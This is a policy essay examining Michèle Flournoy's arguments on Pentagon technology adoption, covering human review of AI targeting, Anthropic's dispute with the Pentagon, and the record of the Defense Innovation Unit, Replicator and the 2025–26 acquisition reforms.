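The most serious objection to Flournoy's position is that people can't check targets properly at this speed. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes. One hundred targets would need about 17 hours of work, which three people could do in a day. Five thousand would need more than 830 hours, or over 100 people working eight-hour shifts. If the military didn't add those people, each target would get less attention. And if the software were wrong about one target in a hundred, they would have 50 errors a day to catch.

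Steckler lists human approval as one of eight barriers. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler still wants to preserve "meaningful human authority", and warns that carelessly handing such decisions to machines would make conflict more likely. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves much room to decide what is appropriate.

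Flournoy's texts suggest part of an answer. She writes that computer vision frees analysts from searching through video and gives them more time for judgment, which only humans can supply. She would also point to testing and to the existing rules that commanders must use AI weapons with care and within the laws of war. But she hopes the same tools will let commanders decide much faster than an enemy can respond, and the time AI saves can't all go to both judgment and speed. In her essay, she doesn't explain how to divide that time or set a minimum for human review, and in a war commanders would be under pressure to choose speed.

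An airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 175 children and teachers, and was under formal investigation when Steckler wrote. He doesn't say that AI helped select the school, so the strike can't yet count as the kind of AI failure Flournoy warned about. If investigators find that AI contributed, the response in Congress will directly test her prediction.

### Anthropic's limits

Flournoy's essay discusses duties that the Pentagon could place on vendors. In 2026 one vendor, Anthropic, sought to limit how the Pentagon used its models. It refused to allow "all lawful use cases" because it objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that attack without human intervention, according to Vincent's October 2026 article for DefenseScoop. On February 27, hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, Hegseth declared the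 company a supply-chain risk, according to Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The label in effect bars defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic. A March letter to Congress, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), objected to the designation and asked lawmakers to set the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Flournoy did not sign it and doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the dispute. A federal judge in San Francisco sided with Anthropic that summer, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action in a parallel case, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Haines was one of 17 former officials who urged the full court to rehear that case. Anthropic's own request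 for a rehearing, filed on October 13, was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

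## Have the Defense Innovation Unit, Replicator and the 2025–26 reforms borne her out?

If Flournoy is right, a Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology should find good prototypes faster than the services buy them. The best-documented such office is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon set up in 2015. DIU invites companies to solve a military problem with commercial technology and awards the winners prototype contracts under Other Transaction Authority. If a prototype works, a service can follow it with a production contract.

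By May 2025, DIU had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion to 411 companies, according to its director at the time, Douglas Beck, in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2025). More than 91 percent of the companies were from outside the traditional defense industry. Beck said 56 percent of the prototypes had led to a production or service contract with a government customer.

That is the closest thing to the count missing from Flournoy's 2020 report, but it doesn't settle the question. DIU counts a contract for a dozen units the same as one for ten thousand, and Beck didn't say whether the 56 percent is a share of all prototypes or only of finished ones, or why the others stopped. A separate Pentagon program, the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, suggests that slow buyers aren't always to blame. Of its first 23 field-tested projects, nine were technically mature enough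 to hand to the services, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history by Kathleen Hicks, Deputy Secretary of Defense under President Biden, and Aaron Sherman, who wrote her speeches. The other 14 apparently weren't ready, which is a problem with innovation rather than adoption.

Beck's successor, West (2026), set a harder test in testimony also titled *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*. He said that getting technology into the hands of troops was "the only measure of transition that matters", but gave no figure for that measure.

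DIU has done well where it had flexible money and a willing buyer. In fiscal 2024 it put $15 million into small drones for Army companies, which are units of up to 200 soldiers, and the Army went from idea to first fielding in six months. Beck, DIU's director at the time, said the Pentagon's own fast-track route for new programs takes two to five years. The Army was then supposed to budget for larger orders itself. This is how Flournoy hoped bridge funding would work, but it is only one example, and Beck chose it.

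Flournoy and Chefitz wanted to enlarge such offices, even though the offices couldn't fund production at scale. Congress has since given DIU much more money, including $983 million for fiscal 2024. Some of this money is "colorless", meaning DIU can spend it on research, procurement or maintenance. According to experts whom Hicks and Sherman cite, a 2025 law raised the flexible funding from $1 billion to $2 billion. DIU can therefore buy some products itself, but Beck still called the services "the true engines of scale".

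The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was less positive. In *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025), Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee that DIU and the Pentagon's funding flexibilities "remain largely workarounds". Major weapons programs were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Some fast-track programs planned five years of rapid prototyping followed by at least five more of development.

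A year later, Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's assistant secretary responsible for the defense industry, reached much the same conclusion. He told a conference in May 2026 that "outside-the-lines initiatives" had not fundamentally improved the core system, according to Breaking Defense's *Working ‘outside the lines’ to scale production isn’t working* (2026). He argued that a promising drone doesn't help troops if the Pentagon can't certify it quickly and industry can't produce it reliably in large numbers. Unlike GAO, Cadenazzi had a reason to find fault with earlier efforts, because he was promoting the administration's own overhaul.

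The 12-year average is weak evidence about DIU itself, which was never meant to build submarines or nuclear missiles. Still, both judgments support Flournoy's view that the main trouble comes after the prototype stage. They also weaken the part of her remedy that calls for enlarging the scouting offices, because a bigger DIU would send more prototypes to the same slow buyers.

### Thousands of drones in two years

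Replicator was an attempt to speed up Pentagon buying. Hicks announced it on August 28, 2023, with the aim of fielding "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in domains such as air and sea. The systems were to be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. They were meant to help offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles.

Hicks created no new office or program for Replicator. The services nominated systems, many of them already in development, and ran the purchases. She and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chaired quarterly meetings to clear obstacles, and DIU coordinated the work between meetings. Officials also worked in parallel on steps they usually take in sequence. They could, for example, confirm a military need on one secure call instead of passing a memo from a regional command to the Joint Staff and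 then to a service over several weeks. Hicks and Sherman write that confirming needs and choosing systems normally takes one to two years. For Replicator's first group of systems, it took from late September to December 2023, and troops received the first systems in May 2024.

Funding Replicator was harder. Hicks needed about $1 billion over two years, but Senate appropriators had just refused to give the Pentagon blanket authority to start programs between budgets. She therefore planned to use existing budget lines and reprogramming. The fiscal 2024 appropriation arrived six months late. While waiting, the Pentagon asked to reprogram $300 million from fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Appropriators instead took back money from the accounts the Pentagon had offered and put more than $200 million for Replicator into the fiscal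 2024 act. For fiscal 2025, Congress passed no regular defense appropriation.

If the Pentagon's second-in-command had to work this hard for a sum that was small by the department's standards, a program manager with a good prototype has little chance of getting funded. The episode is better evidence for Flournoy's complaint about budget rules than the example of the unnamed AI company in her 2020 report.

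Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's principal deputy director, put more weight on culture. At *Replicator and Beyond*, a Brookings Institution panel in August 2025, she said Hicks had attributed the innovation problem much more to culture than to legal powers or budgets. But Kumar's main point about budgets was that the Pentagon didn't need a larger total, and she called the freedom to move from development to production without reprogramming "super helpful". Flournoy blames both the budget rules and the incentives, so her account is compatible with Kumar's.

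### How many arrived?

Public evidence suggests that Replicator had delivered hundreds of autonomous systems, not thousands, by its August 2025 deadline. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is secret. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) examined whether the first systems met the needs of US forces in the Pacific, but it is classified and has no redacted version.

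The closest thing to a congressional count is the Congressional Research Service's statement that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of Replicator systems by summer 2025. Its source is one former official, apparently T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase and spoke on the Brookings panel. He had left in June, so his figure describes the total about two months before the deadline. DefenseScoop (2025) also reported that several current and former officials had suggested the total was in the hundreds. Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether Replicator met its goal on time, but think it may have done so since.

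Allen considered it "mission accomplished", because thousands more drones were on contract and still coming off the assembly line when he left. That is generous, since the goal was to field them within two years. He had a better argument in the story of an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took command. A year later, the commander had found in exercises that Replicator's drones were among his most lethal weapons. (His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.)

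At a House hearing in October 2023, two analysts had warned that Replicator might run into trouble. Paul Scharre supported the initiative in CNAS's *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), but warned that the Pentagon would be tempted to add requirements and protection until the drones were no longer cheap. He also noted that DIU's successes had often been small solutions to one-off problems. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, was more doubtful. In *House Armed Services Committee*, he saw little evidence that the Pentagon and industry could field thousands of useful systems in two years.

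On the public evidence, Clark was right about the deadline. Scharre's warning is harder to check because the Pentagon has published little about costs. Kumar said American drones still cost several times what some adversaries pay for theirs, but she blamed low production, not extra requirements.

Replicator's delays complicate Flournoy's diagnosis because factories and suppliers also limited delivery. She places the main blockage before the production contract, but most of the thousands of drones Replicator put under contract still hadn't arrived when Allen left. Kumar recalled that the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until it finds a target, was being made only in single digits before Replicator. Allen pointed to batteries, which depend on minerals processed almost entirely in China and Malaysia.

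Clark's testimony suggests that the two explanations are linked, with weak demand leading to weak production, as Flournoy might expect. The Pentagon had bought so few uncrewed systems that companies had little reason to build factories for them, and some that did lost money. If weak demand was the cause, it could take years for better buying rules to lead to many more drones.

Clark was more worried about how the military would use the drones. He argued that numbers alone were unlikely to deter China, which can field targets more cheaply than the United States can hit them. He wanted the Pentagon to start with the problems commanders face and combine existing drones with other forces in ways China would find hard to predict.

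Some critics' further claim that the drones came with no concept for using them seems too harsh. According to Kumar, regional commanders were in charge of developing one, and Replicator also paid for software to help different drones work together. But she admitted she had thought first about hardware, and Allen said the military still had to work out where the drones fit. Flournoy had asked for new concepts of operation alongside new equipment since 2019, so the critics were making her point. Her October 2023 essay, written soon after the launch, mentions only the program's promise.

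Hicks and Sherman recount a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Replicator had moved to a new group under Special Operations Command, partly because of delays. In December 2026, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. The command could provide a permanent home for software that several services share, which Kumar said Replicator lacked.

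### An overhaul of the whole system

Replicator depended on unusual attention from the deputy secretary of defense. When asked how the Pentagon might run 50 such projects at once, Allen replied that a deputy secretary doesn't have time to lead 50 programs. A lasting reform would have to make ordinary purchases faster without that attention.

The Trump administration says it is attempting this. The Department of War's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for replacing "a culture of compliance" with one of "speed and execution". New portfolio acquisition executives are to run groups of related programs, with more authority over money and requirements, and buyers are to consider commercial products first. In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth put the Pentagon's innovation offices under its chief technology officer, Emil Michael.

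| What Flournoy proposed | What the Pentagon did or planned in 2025–26 | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Manage emerging technologies as portfolios and move money to the best ones | Portfolio executives with wider authority | Congress still limits transfers |
| Get officials to use their flexible contracting powers | Other Transaction Authority as a default for buying software | Very little |
| Buy trial quantities before the requirement is settled | Let companies demonstrate solutions to a stated problem, then compete for production money | Congress must still fund the purchases |
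| Create a specialist corps of software buyers with its own rewards | New training, longer terms in the job and bonuses for successful risk-taking | Covers acquisition staff in general |
| Expand testing and keep standards high | More test equipment and ranges, but less oversight | Weaker independent checks |
| Have innovation offices collaborate | Put them under one technology chief | More central control |

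Much of this resembles what Flournoy asked for, but that doesn't show that she caused any of it, since many others had proposed similar changes. One advisory panel made 93 recommendations in 2019 alone, and the strategy's plans for the budget process draw on a congressional commission that made another 28 in 2024.

The administration departs most clearly from Flournoy's recommendations in how it treats the innovation offices. In 2020, Flournoy and Chefitz wanted the offices to work together rather than be consolidated. One leader may be better at stopping duplication, but a company with an unusual idea may find fewer independent offices willing to try it. Hegseth also wants DIU to be "small, fast, and focused", according to West, whereas Flournoy wanted offices like it to grow. Given GAO's criticism of workarounds, Hegseth's approach may be better, provided that the services take over what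 DIU starts.

Other parts depend on Congress. A summary line in the U.S. Department of War strategy says that program leaders will be able to move money "without congressional approval", but the detailed text says only that officials will "explore options" for flexible funding while keeping Congress informed. Two months later, appropriators refused the Army's request for higher transfer limits. The Pentagon also wants help from Congress with longer contracts, bonuses for officials and a penalty for some companies that file groundless protests after losing a contract.

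### Speed, price and quality

The case against the overhaul is that speed can weaken control over what the Pentagon pays and what it gets. Under the strategy, officials would favor equipment that arrives sooner even if it doesn't meet every requirement. They would also cut contracting rules, "especially the Truth in Negotiations Act", which makes companies disclose their costs on many contracts without real price competition. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether a sole supplier's price is fair. Portfolio executives would also directly supervise testing staff, whose findings could delay a program, even if the executives' own bosses reward speed.

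The reformers reply that delay is dangerous too. Beck argued that the Pentagon should accept more financial and reputational risk now to avoid greater risk to its forces later. The strategy relies on new competitors to hold down prices and on performance scorecards to reveal troubled programs.

Their best example so far is the Drone Dominance Program, which started in February 2026 with $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. Companies compete in four rounds, and experienced military drone operators judge the results. West says each round should bring better drones, larger orders and lower prices.

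This is a good way to buy cheap drones that many companies can make, because a bad choice in one round costs little and the Pentagon can correct it in the next. Buying a submarine this way would be much harder. According to the strategy, the number of prime contractors has fallen from 51 after the Cold War to five that develop the most critical weapons, so competition is weakest for some of the most expensive purchases.

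GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and that some of the most expensive programs were postponing milestones. The strategy was only eight months old by then, too new to have changed much in programs that take a decade or more. GAO suggested requiring mature technologies, a quality check it thought could speed up delivery.
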